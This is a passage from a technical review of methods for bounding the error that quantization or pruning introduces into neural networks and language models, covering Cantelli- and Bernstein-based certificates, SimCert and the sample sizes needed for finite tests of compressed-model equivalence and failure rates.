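Instead of randomising the rounding, one can fix the compressed model and treat the input as random. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* starts from the exact recurrence for a linear stack, in which each layer transforms the old error eₖ₋₁ and adds ΔWₖ times its input x̂ₖ₋₁ in the compressed model. It then replaces the operator norms with the amplification that actually occurs on each input:

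aₖ = ‖Wₖ eₖ₋₁‖ / ‖eₖ₋₁‖ and bₖ = ‖ΔWₖ x̂ₖ₋₁‖ / ‖x̂ₖ₋₁‖.

These ratios never exceed ‖Wₖ‖ and ‖ΔWₖ‖, and they can be much smaller. Suppose we already have limits A on the old error and B on the layer's input. The new error is then at most aₖA + bₖB, which varies with the input. If this quantity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality says that it exceeds

μ + σ √((1 − δ)/δ)

with probability at most δ. This value becomes the limit A for the next layer. The mean and standard deviation must be those over inputs on which the earlier limits hold, and the failure probabilities add up across layers.

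Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so its limits are wide. For δ = 1%, the limit is nearly 10 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. Applying the inequality at every layer makes the bound grow exponentially with depth. Suppose aₖ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each of 64 layers. Dividing a total failure probability of 1% equally among the layers leaves about 0.016% for each, which puts the limit on aₖ at 80 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.8. The limit on an inherited error then grows by a factor of 1.8 per layer, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ over all 64 layers.

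A second version avoids this by applying the inequality only once. It follows the recurrence through the whole network for each input to get an upper limit G on that input's output error. It then applies Cantelli's inequality to the distribution of G, which must have a finite variance. This version covers whole networks with attention, normalisation and residual connections. It does not need a Lipschitz constant for attention, because it uses the actual amplification on each input. G still adds the lengths of errors that meet at a residual connection, so it does not account for the cancellation observed in trained language models.

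Computing G requires running both models, which already gives the exact output error on each input. For a guarantee alone, one could apply Cantelli's inequality directly to these measured errors. The layer-by-layer calculation is useful because it shows where the error arises.

Either way, the theorem requires the true mean and variance, and estimates from calibration data alone do not guarantee the limit. Suppose the output error is 1 on most inputs but 1,000 on one input in 10,000. A calibration set of 256 inputs misses the rare case about 97% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then 0, so the formula gives a limit of 1 at every confidence level. This limit is false at δ = 0.001%, because 0.01% of inputs exceed it.

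The practical method derived from this analysis has no such guarantee. It scores each group of layers by the mean and spread of its local error, then gives more bits to the sensitive groups. On an image-denoising network with 64 convolutional layers, it reached a quality of 34.40 decibels at an average of 4 bits per weight, compared with 28.98 when every layer got 4 bits and 34.66 for the original network. The experiments also include an image generator, but no language model.

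### SimCert

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) combines computed bounds with random inputs. It first tracks both networks together, as differential verifiers do, to obtain two linear functions of the input that enclose the output change throughout a region. If pruning has removed neurons, it puts each one back with an output of zero so that the layers of the two networks line up.

They then assume that the input's entries are independent and bounded, for example uniformly distributed within the region. Each linear function becomes a sum of independent terms, and Bernstein's inequality limits the probability that it exceeds the tolerance. For a deviation of t from the mean, this limit is

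exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)),

where σ² is the variance and M is the largest possible deviation. An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on ranges and ignores the variance.

Li and colleagues give an example with a single input x, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The output change lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at least 13.9% that the change stays within the tolerance, and Bernstein's inequality gives at least 23.6%. Calculating the probability directly from the two linear bounds gives at least 77.8%, so most of the looseness in this example comes from the inequalities.

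The experiments used ReLU networks, from collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons to an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. For digit classifiers in which 15 pixels could vary, SimCert certified 44% to 53% larger ranges than PROVEN at a probability of 99.99%.

The next table gives certified ranges for the five-layer classifier after pruning, with 30 randomly chosen pixels allowed to vary. The tolerance was larger for heavier pruning, so the rows are not directly comparable.

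| Share pruned | Tolerance | Range for all inputs | Range for 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Allowing 0.01% of inputs to fail enlarged the certified range by only 9% to 20%. SimCert depends on linear bounds that must hold for every input in the region, so any slack in those bounds carries over to its result. Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Text also violates the independence assumption, because the words in a sentence depend on each other.

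Even a correct 99.99% guarantee would leave many failures in heavy use. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could average up to 1,000 failures a day. If the guarantee applied to single token positions, a text of 1,000 tokens could have up to a 10% chance of containing a failure. An attacker can also try to find the inputs that the guarantee excludes.

### What a finite test can establish

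Testing requires no Lipschitz constants and works for a model of any size, but benchmark averages can hide most of what changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics questions with five different calibration samples. GPTQ had an accuracy of 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. The two versions differed in correctness on 17.66% of items, with only GPTQ right on 9.12% and only AWQ right on 8.54%, and these differences mostly cancelled in the averages.

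This comparison, the most extreme of eight, was between two compressed models. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. These counts exclude cases in which one wrong answer replaced another.

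To show that two accuracies differ by less than a margin M, one needs enough questions to rule out a larger difference in either direction. If the models disagree on a share p of items, Singh calculates the required number as

(2.49)² × p / M².

This allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent. With p = 17.66% and a margin of two points, it requires 2,730 questions, nearly three times the number tested. Singh says this gives an 80% chance of declaring the models equivalent if their true accuracies are equal, but the chance is only about 60%, because the test has to rule out a difference in both directions. An 80% chance would take about 3,780 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. None of the 16 published equivalence claims Singh examined stated a numerical margin in advance.

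A test can also bound the failure rate directly. Suppose a failure means that compression turns a refusal into an answer, and that n independently chosen prompts produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.30%, because a higher rate would do so less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

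The same formula turns measured logit changes into a bound. In Wu and Xu's experiment, the largest change across 500 questions was 2.34. If those questions were a random sample from a wider set of prompts, with 95% confidence at most 0.6% of that set would have a larger change at the first generated token. The 2.34 limit is far below the ceiling of 128 in the earlier example, and it applies to a real model with seven billion weights.

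The calculation requires independent tests drawn from the distribution of interest. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so 1,000 tokens from one document do not count as 1,000 tests. Prompts that developers used to tune the quantizer do not count either. The limit also offers little assurance against deliberate attacks. If the two models disagree on a prompt that makes up one billionth of ordinary traffic, three million random tests have only about a 0.3% chance of including it, but someone searching for disagreements might still find it.
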